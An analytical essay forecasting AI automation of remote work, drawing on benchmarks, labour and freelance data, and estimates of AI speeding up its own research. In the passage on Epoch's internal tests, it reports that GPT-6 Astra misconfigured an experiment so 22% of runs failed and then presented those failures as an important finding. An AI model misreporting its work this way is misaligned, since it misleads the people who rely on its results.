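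GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, tests AI on more realistic work. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, each task takes place in a simulated workplace and has a default time limit of eight hours. In one task, the AI has to find the facts for a private-equity deal in about 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law when the test came out.

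At the test's launch, the best model, Opus 5.5, scored 12% overall. Less than four weeks later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reported 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. Extending a straight line through 12% and 19.3% to reach 100% around the end of August 2027 would be an even worse forecast than the ones above, because the companies happened to release new models soon after the test came out.

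SemiAnalysis chose GDPx's 11 fields because it thinks the best AI will be most valuable in them, not to represent remote work as a whole. The fields include chip design and quantitative trading, and all are weighted equally. In cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI do what people intend), safety filters sometimes stop a model from attempting a task. A model blocked from every task in these three fields could score at most 73%, however capable it was. But remote work includes biology and cybersecurity, and a client in those fields may find a blocked model no more useful than an incapable one.

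### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested AI more directly by giving it the work that its own staff do and holding it to the same standards. The idea came from Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do his job. The agents failed every task, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

The newer version of the test covers more of Epoch's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how six models were tested on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected all of the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

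In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token limits so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who did this would have to redo much of the analysis, even if the code and charts were fine. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

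Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index.

AI can score 65% and still fail at nearly all of the work. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. If each chance rose to 95%, it would meet all ten about 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how AI can improve steadily while failing nearly every task for years, then succeed at most of them soon afterwards. This is also a reason to expect Remote Labor Index scores to follow an S-curve instead of a straight line.

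Results from AA-Briefcase, another test, described in The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, fit this pattern. Models carry out multi-week projects using thousands of emails, chat messages and other files. Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. The stronger models usually handled the obvious requirements but missed details that they could have found only by combining several sources.

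Epoch's test is limited to 11 tasks at one research organisation, and it leaves out some of what AI can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch has now partly automated that step. The Remote Labor Index left out content writing for a similar reason. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that current AI fails because those leave room to measure progress. A low score on a new benchmark is therefore weak evidence that full automation is far away, and a series of new benchmarks with low scores can make it seem that AI isn't improving.

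### From projects to jobs

Even a score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could do all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model with that score might still be worse than people at the kinds of work the index leaves out. Brand and Burnham argue that the tasks in all three tests they compare are well defined and self-contained, while part of a job is working out what the tasks should be.

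None of the three tests includes the back-and-forth that can come with in-house work. On the Remote Labor Index, a freelancer receives a finished brief and the right files. An in-house designer might first have to discover that two managers want different things, find last year's artwork and learn that the legal department has banned one of the advertisement's claims. The managers may also change their minds after the first draft.

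Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to change jobs without fully automating them. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do with coding agents. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, draws a similar line. He thinks Anthropic's latest model is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, but notes that in most actual jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. (For remote jobs the computer is involved in nearly everything, so the gap should be smaller, though dealing with other people remains.)

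AI could have very large effects without fully automating a job. Suppose a designer spends 60% of her time producing designs and the rest on meetings, planning and checking. If AI produced all the designs and she spent an extra 10% of her old working hours checking them, each project would take her half as long. A company with a fixed amount of design work would need half as many designers. But design would not be fully automated under the definition used for timelines, because AI couldn't do the remaining work.

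These tests can't measure how much longer the rest would take. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having been trained narrowly for the test, would probably have general skills that also let it learn new jobs. If so, the gap between projects and jobs might close quickly. But their argument assumes an AI that can do all current remote work, and their index covers only part of that work. Erdil's view that the last tasks will be the hardest suggests the gap might close slowly, since the remaining tasks may be the ones that require judgement and coordination.

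The 2028 and 2030 dates from the two simplest curves therefore apply to a particular kind of freelance project. Both are much earlier than Erdil's median of about 2045 for all remote work. To keep that median, someone who accepted either curve would have to believe either that AI will need 15 years or more to learn the parts of remote jobs that the index leaves out, or that the curve will flatten well before it reaches the top.

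## What adoption and employment data show

Unlike tests of what AI could do, economic statistics measure what people and companies have done with it. Erdil briefly considered one such statistic, labour's share of US income. He noted that extending its trend would put full automation of remote work a century or more away, and he didn't use it. He was right not to, because this kind of series hardly moves until automation is nearly complete, even if that is only a short time away.

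Suppose AI revenue triples every year from the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in August 2026, every dollar of it replaces a dollar of wages, and world output stays at $115 trillion.

| Date | AI revenue | Wages replaced, as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | $0.1 trillion | 0.1% |
| August 2027 | $0.3 trillion | 0.3% |
| August 2028 | $0.9 trillion | 0.8% |
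| August 2029 | $2.8 trillion | 2.5% |
| August 2030 | $8.5 trillion | 7.4% |
| Mid-2031 | $20 trillion | 17% |

In August 2027, a forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two rows would conclude that remote wages would last another 94 years, but in this scenario they last less than four. If AI companies captured only 10% of the value of their work, labour's share would start to fall visibly about two years sooner. Full automation would also come two years sooner, so forecasters would get no more warning from it.

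The signal would be even harder to see in practice, because people who lose one kind of work often find another. If a translator becomes a nurse, for example, nursing wages may replace the lost translation income.

### National statistics

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a university research group, follows twelve US series that should move if AI brings explosive growth, meaning growth that no longer depends on the supply of workers. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), seven of the twelve showed no evidence of this as of May 2026, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. By 1 July, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the count was six, four and two:

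| Evidence | Series |
|---|---|
| None | Growth in output, in labour productivity, in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) and in energy use; two measures of capital's share of value along supply chains |
| Mild | Real interest rates; growth in electricity generation; computing equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets |
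| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |

A series can count as "strong evidence" under the Stanford lab's rule just by continuing a rise that began long before ChatGPT, and both of the series rated strong had been rising that long. The lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019, then simulates the values it might have taken if the trend had gone flat in 2010. It rates the evidence as strong if the past year's average is higher than 95% of the simulations, and mild if it is higher than 80%. Capital's share of income is also roughly what remains after labour's share, so the two shares are not independent evidence. The same slow trend that would put automation a century away in Erdil's example counts as strong evidence of transformation under the lab's rule.

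If nothing had changed since 2010 and the twelve series were independent, we would expect two or three to show at least mild evidence of a change by chance. Six did, but the series aren't independent, and companies would buy more computers and software during an AI boom whether or not the AI could replace anyone.

We can't infer much about timelines from the neutral series either. In the modest scenario from Korinek and colleagues, AI adds only about 0.4 percentage points a year to US growth up to 2030, which ordinary swings in growth could easily hide. Explosive growth is also harder to reach than full automation of remote work, since an economy could automate all its remote work and still be short of builders.

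### Use by firms and workers

In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of businesses that report using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. If we extend this trend with a logistic curve, as we did for the Remote Labor Index, the share reaches 50% in late 2029 and 95% in 2037. A straight line reaches 50% in early 2031. These dates are much later than the ones from project tests, but they are for firms adopting AI rather than for AI completing projects. The survey counts a firm once whether it uses AI to draft a few emails or to replace half its staff, and it counts small and large firms equally.

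Surveys of workers give higher figures but disagree about whether use is rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* website compares three. The polling company Gallup and the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming find that the share of people using generative AI at work is still rising towards 50%, while Hartley and colleagues find that it has fallen. The website also reports a survey of firms in four countries. US firms used AI the most but expected little further increase, and firms in Britain, Germany and Australia expected to catch up.

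The Stanford economist Nick Bloom and his colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, and most said AI had made little measurable difference to their firms. Bloom gave this summary in a press release from Upwork (2026), a company he advises. If many firms use AI but few can measure an effect, the share of firms using it is a poor proxy for the share of work it does.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

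Payroll records offer a more direct measure. Stanford's Canaries Dashboard uses data from ADP, a company that runs payroll for one in six US workers and is a partner in the project. The sample consists of 25,000 firms that stayed in the data for the five years to April 2026, which together employed 4.6 million people with a known occupation in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Stanford Digital Economy Lab ranks over 730 occupations by how many of their tasks AI could speed up, then compares employment growth since that month:

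| Yearly change in employment | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| Ages 22–25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |

For the youngest workers, these rates add up to a rise in employment of about 7% in the least exposed jobs and a fall of about 12% in the most exposed. Employment of software developers and customer service workers in this age group fell substantially. The lab also used usage records from Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young people's employment fell, or grew more slowly, where handing over tasks was common, but it had no clear relationship with working alongside Claude.

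This looks like an early sign of automation, but remote work may be the cause instead. Lambert and Schindler (2026), whose paper the lab summarises, also find that firms are hiring a smaller share of junior staff in AI-exposed jobs, but conclude that exposure to remote work can explain it. Employers might find it harder to train a beginner who is at home. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose 2025 paper the dashboard extends, had found that the decline remained after they controlled for remote work. The two causes are hard to separate because they affect nearly the same occupations. If someone can do a job entirely at a computer, they can do it from home, and a language model is likely to help with it.

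Studies that compare firms by their use of AI also conflict. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger find that junior employment in the US fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard find the same age pattern in Denmark, but it is not connected to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. The Danish result is evidence against AI as the main cause, though staff may use AI without encouragement. The Budget Lab at Yale, which uses a government survey of households rather than payroll data, finds little relationship between AI exposure and employment overall.

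Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be small relative to total employment. Workers aged 22–25 made up 7.4% of the payroll sample, and the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI employed 38% of all workers in the sample. If the same share of young workers were in those occupations, the missing jobs would be about 0.5% of all jobs in the sample. The decline could still be an important early sign, since firms can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone. But extrapolating from it to a date for full automation would be a mistake, because employment of experienced workers in the same occupations has not fallen comparably.

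### The freelance market

Freelancing is the closest real-world counterpart to the Remote Labor Index, which took most of its projects from Upwork. Clients there buy one project at a time, so they can switch to AI without laying anyone off.

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each type of work by the share of its tasks for which a language model could cut the time needed by at least half without loss of quality. They then compared how contracts per freelancer changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed types of work. In translation, the most exposed type, contracts per freelancer fell by about 7.0% relative to unexposed work. Over the last four quarters, the gap was 9.6%.

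Siddiq and Zhang also tested what clients considered when hiring. For each quarter, they built a model that predicted a freelancer's contracts from their profile and hourly rate, and measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed work, the contribution of skills, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% relative to unexposed work, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. Clients also moved towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients may expect AI to even out the quality of the work, making an expensive expert less worth the money. If so, AI can lower a freelancer's earnings even while people still do every project.

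The 9.6% probably understates the decline. The sample includes only freelancers whose profiles were still visible in March 2026, so anyone who gave up and closed their account is missing. The comparison group may also have lost work to AI. Audio and music production, for example, counts as unexposed because a language model alone can't do much of it, but other AI systems can now generate music. On the other hand, the study leaves out freelancers who joined after 2022, and they may have won some of the contracts that established translators lost.

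A straight line from zero in November 2022 through 9.6% would reach 100% in the early 2050s, even for the type of work that language models speed up most. This suggests a long timeline, but the contracts end in March 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was still about 4%, so they can't show how clients reacted to the models that reached 8% and 16% that summer.

In August 2026, Upwork cut its revenue forecast for the year from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, partly because it expected AI to automate work faster. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* (2026) also attributes the cut to changes to Google search that were sending Upwork fewer new clients. Third-quarter revenue was $186 million, slightly above the company's forecast of $176–184 million. In its remarks to investors, Upwork (2026) described a shift towards more complex work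 and larger clients.

Freelancers who use AI may be gaining some of the work that others lose. In its yearly workforce study, Upwork reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Total spending on this work therefore rose by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. OpenAI sells AI and Upwork sells access to freelancers, so both benefit if clients believe they need the two together. The budget data also leave out projects that clients no longer post.

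Contract data miss every project that a client would once have posted and now does alone. PYMNTS's *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* (2026), a consumer survey produced with the company WorkWhile, gives some idea of how common these projects are. It asked 2,098 Americans in September about work such as writing, design and programming. Of those who had needed such work, 57.5% had used AI to do it themselves and 19.1% had paid someone. We can't count everyone in the first group as a lost customer, because many of them would never have hired a freelancer for a birthday card or a cover letter.

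### The lag between capability and use

In an online exchange with Greenblatt, a commenter who works with language models in industry, but outside the AI companies, expected a gap of one to ten years between AI that could automate most remote work and AI that actually does most of it. Greenblatt replied that once AI was speeding up AI research, it might advance from excellent software engineer to vastly superhuman within a year or two. The commenter agreed but still expected a delay before ordinary companies benefited. He compared AI to self-driving cars, which he said have to be so much better than human drivers that nobody can justify delaying their adoption.

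These views are compatible, because Greenblatt was describing how fast capability might grow and the commenter how fast managers make decisions. Much better AI would presumably shorten the delay, since a manager has less reason to hesitate over a system that clearly outperforms the whole department. Companies would still need contracts, security checks and someone to take responsibility for mistakes.

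The lag limits what we can infer about capability from adoption data. Suppose AI becomes able to do all remote work in 2029 but takes ten years to reach the point of doing half of it. Or suppose the capability arrives in 2036 and reaching that point takes three years. AI would be doing half of remote work in 2039 in both cases, and the adoption figures for 2026 could be identical. Slow adoption today is therefore consistent with capable AI arriving within three years and companies taking longer to use it, so a forecaster who concludes that capability is far off could be wrong.

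These data are better for measuring the lag itself, using tasks that AI can already do. Language models have been useful translators for several years, but Upwork's translators had lost only about a tenth of their contracts relative to unexposed work. Epoch AI, which studies AI, partly automated its basic chart-making soon after a model could do it. The lag for remote work as a whole is probably between these two, and nearer to the lag for translation, because most employers don't follow new models closely.

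A sharper test would look at freelance contracts for video, 3D modelling and graphic design since mid-2026, when AI's scores on such projects jumped. If clients began to buy less of this work within a few months, the lag for simple projects is short, and a forecaster could give more weight to dates based on capability. Siddiq and Zhang's exposure scores would not suit this test, because they measure only what a language model can do with text.

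## Could AI research speed itself up first?

The lag between capability and use should be shortest inside AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research before anyone else can buy it. If AI learned to do AI research long before it learned bookkeeping or management, progress could accelerate through software improvements alone while most offices carried on as before. Extrapolations from past revenue or scores would then give dates that are too late.

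### How the feedback works

Suppose an AI company has a model that can write research code, run experiments and interpret the results. The company runs many copies on chips it already owns, and they find ways to achieve the same capability with less computing power. It uses the savings to train a more capable model or run more copies. Either change speeds up research on the same chips, so the next improvement comes sooner. Each round still takes time, because the company has to train a new model to get the full benefit of a new method. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August 2026, which made very fast speed-ups less likely in its forecasts.

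Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define software efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They start from a standard economic model of innovation:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

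Here A is software efficiency, R is research effort and k is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps and is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Once AI does all the research, effort can grow in proportion to software efficiency, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of efficiency speeds up growth if λ/β is above 1 and slows it if λ/β is below 1. The table assumes efficiency is initially tripling every year. It uses λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4 for a ratio of 2, and swaps them for a ratio of 0.5.

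| Software efficiency, as a multiple of today's | Years if λ/β = 2 | Years if λ/β = 1 | Years if λ/β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 34 |

The last tenfold gain takes less than three months with a ratio of 2 and almost 22 years with a ratio of 0.5. With a ratio of 0.5, growth slows by 24% per doubling, much like the revenue slowdown that Erdil expects. But the first doubling takes about the same time in every column, so a forecaster who had seen software efficiency double once could hardly tell the three cases apart.

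In the fastest case, the formula reaches infinity after 2.3 years, which can't happen. Some improvements have obvious limits. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can only double its speed. AI may also help with some parts of training and not others. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, which would stall unless AI also began to improve whatever was holding progress back.

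### Estimates of the feedback

When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, research effort must be rising just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. λ/β then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have been tripling each year, which gives a ratio of 1, on the borderline.

That ratio would be enough to answer the question only if AI did all the research. While people still do much of it, a gain in capability might add only a little to total research effort. So Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research productivity rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If the ratio is 1, progress keeps accelerating by itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which requires an increase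 of about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and coding is only part of research. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

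This conclusion is more sensitive to the inputs than it looks. They cite several estimates of how fast software has improved, and the required gain per point changes a lot if we put each of them into their formula:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | λ/β | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
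| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate of software progress, the 9% gain would already be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than the table assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now more than tripling each year, λ/β is lower than the table suggests, and a larger gain would be needed.

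Historical studies don't resolve this. Cunningham and colleagues cite two, one by Erdil and two co-authors and one by Eth and Davidson, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025. Both estimate that software progress does not accelerate by itself when research effort stays constant. In the formula, this means only that β is above zero, so improvements get harder to find. The estimates don't show whether a growing supply of AI researchers could more than make up for that difficulty.

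### The compute bottleneck

Researchers test most AI ideas by training models, which requires chips. About 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model, rather than to final training runs. If extra researchers can't easily make up for a lack of experiments, then at a company that suddenly had a million AI researchers, most of them would be waiting for chips.

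The elasticity of substitution (σ), used earlier for remote and in-person work, measures this too. Research effort can be written as

R = [½L^ρ + ½E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

where L is research labour and E is the computing power available for experiments. The table holds E constant and shows how much effort rises as the number of researchers grows.

| Researchers, as a multiple of today's | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
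|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

When σ is 0.5, adding researchers can at most double research effort, and the acceleration ends almost immediately. Even when σ is 1, effort grows only with the square root of the number of researchers. This halves the effective value of λ, so the fastest case in the earlier table, with a ratio of 2, slows to steady exponential growth.

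In 2025 Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI companies from changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing power. A company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy much more of whichever gets cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The data are poor, and it is unclear whether experiments have to get bigger as the models do. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, which eases the shortage. If they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the leading ones, better software helps much less.

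In an online discussion of Erdil's essay, a commenter used AI companies' spending to question whether experiments strictly limit progress. If they did, slowing researchers down might matter a great deal while speeding them up would achieve little, and it would be a strange coincidence for today's companies to be right at the point where extra research labour stops helping. The commenter thought companies split their spending roughly evenly between labour and equipment, which makes a sharp limit just above the present level of labour less plausible. But a hundredfold increase in labour would take companies very far from any mix they have tried.

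Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap survey of research managers on how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A randomised experiment would be better but expensive.

### Erdil's objections

Erdil gives three reasons to doubt software-only acceleration. First, he thinks people underrate how hard a researcher's job is to automate. Real research happens in a messy environment and involves many details beyond writing code and reasoning about experiments, so he expects it to be about as hard to automate as remote work in general.

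The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI's agents do far better at some research tasks than at others, and its researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing what to work on. But AI companies have a strong incentive to automate their own work first, and many of their tasks are easy to check automatically, which helps with training. In Anthropic's own assessment of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. That would be surprising if research judgement were going to be among the last things AI learns.

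Erdil also expects shortages of computing power and data to stop the acceleration. He thinks it would die out if cognitive effort grew by many orders of magnitude and little else changed. His point about computing power is the argument about σ. On data, Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher who attributes most software progress to better data, and a study that finds most software progress gets more out of the same data. AI systems could help produce training material for jobs with clear right answers. It is less clear how they would get good data on handling an unhappy client without working with clients.

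His remaining objection is that important software improvements often work only at large scale. A new method may save a great deal of computing power in a huge training run and nothing in a small one. The estimates in the table above point this way, with efficiency growing 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula:

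capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

T is training compute. If T is 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. But if A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 until the company gets more chips. If AI progress works this way, automated researchers could discover excellent methods that the company couldn't use.

Erdil calls these objections "not very strong", and he thinks software-only acceleration is about as likely as not if they fail. On that basis, he gives a 10% chance of a tenfold speed-up within a decade that lasts at least a few months while the stock of chips at most doubles. These estimates imply about an 80% chance that the objections hold, which is high for arguments he considers weak.

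The 10% also refers to a very demanding event. The world's stock of AI chips has recently doubled about every seven months, so the whole episode would have to happen within about seven months unless chip growth slowed. Greenblatt's median expectation of four or five years of progress in one year would not count, although it could bring full automation forward by years. In a 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029, while superforecasters gave it 8%.

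### AIs faster and smarter than people

In the same discussion, Greenblatt argued that Erdil's picture leaves out AIs that are much faster and smarter than any human. He imagined a civilisation in which the smartest person was like today's median human and everyone's brain ran 50 times slower. He thinks its technology would advance much more slowly than ours. By the same reasoning, many fields should speed up a great deal if hundreds of thousands of AIs ran at 50 times human speed and each was as far above the best human as the best human is above the median. Their speed alone would let them do the work of over ten million people.

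Another commenter doubted that Erdil would reject the thought experiment. Erdil's essay is mostly about the point when AI first becomes able to do all remote work, and he doesn't expect AI to be much faster than people at most tasks by then. He could accept that much smarter AIs would transform technology and still think they will arrive only after that point.

Greenblatt answered that companies can choose where to use fast AI. They can already pay more to run a model over ten times faster than normal. If fast thinking is especially valuable in AI research, they will buy it there long before they can afford to automate every office job. By the time they turned to the rest of the economy, their AIs would probably be far beyond human level. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will improve evenly across all jobs. But it depends on faster thinking speeding up research, so it doesn't settle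 the dispute about experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues note that a smaller version of the economic feedback Erdil expects already works within individual companies. A better model brings in revenue or investment, which pays for chips, which help train the next model. This loop doesn't require AI to automate the economy first. It is slower than software feedback because somebody has to make and install the chips, but it could ease the shortages that Erdil expects to stop the acceleration.

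### Extrapolating coding uplift

The AI Futures Project's preferred forecasting method extends the trend in coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the project assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the milestone in May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

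| Assumption | Months to go | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | February 2030 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | 25 | September 2028 |

The date depends much more on the starting uplift and the doubling time than on the final threshold. Both inputs are hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Engineers surveyed by Anthropic gave an average estimate of 4, and Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour.

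The doubling time comes partly from Anthropic's surveys, where reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed, meaning uplift above 1, therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's previous trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower. If employees always exaggerated uplift by the same proportion, the doubling time would be roughly right once uplift was well above 1. But if they became more enthusiastic as the tools improved, some of the measured growth would reflect their enthusiasm rather than progress.

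Kokotajlo expects uplift to go from 2 to 3 in five months, and the project forecasts that the capabilities index will gain about 6 points in that time. Together, these imply that coding speed increases by between 6% and 7% per point. With a fixed doubling time, that figure would approach 11% as uplift grew, still below the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues require for self-sustaining acceleration. So a forecaster can expect an Automated Coder by 2028 without believing that AI progress is about to become self-sustaining.

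Other members of the project expect a longer wait. In April, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2030. In August, his colleague Brendan Halstead put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model's figures were 70% and nearly 90%, which he lowered because they seemed too confident. All the project's forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically possible, so a pause or new regulation would push the dates back.

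### Measurements at Anthropic

Uplift measures how much AI helps individual engineers, but the question for timelines is whether models are improving faster. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, which is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the capabilities index about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

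The result depends on how METR analyses the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different treatments of the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI assistance. If we apply that share to the main estimate, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, or about 1.3 times as fast if we use the lower estimate of 1.4.

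METR reached its own conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. In a response reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

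The measurement also relies heavily on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), argues that a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the results from public models alone. He thinks the later internal models rule that out. He also reports that Greenblatt, one of the better-known advocates of short timelines, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's main estimate was well above that.

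Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI automating research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR but wasn't involved in the report, thinks Anthropic already has. The central estimate of 1.9 is just under 2, but the policy also covers acceleration that Anthropic expects, and METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent more.

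Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But progress can double in speed even when the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose a company gives all its researchers a tool that triples their output. Progress speeds up, then slows as improvements get harder to find, unless the company keeps adding people, chips or better tools. Anthropic has been adding all of these. METR's finding therefore doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, who modeled what would happen if the number of staff and chips stopped growing.

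Employees reported far larger gains. Those using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls and interviews. They could be roughly right about individual tasks and still be consistent with a twofold acceleration overall. If AI made half of the necessary work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole process would be about 1.8 times as fast. For a tenfold acceleration, AI would have to speed up nearly everything, including the experiments that people and agents wait for.

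### Measurements at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes more detail about everyday research work, all of it self-reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's November update, estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
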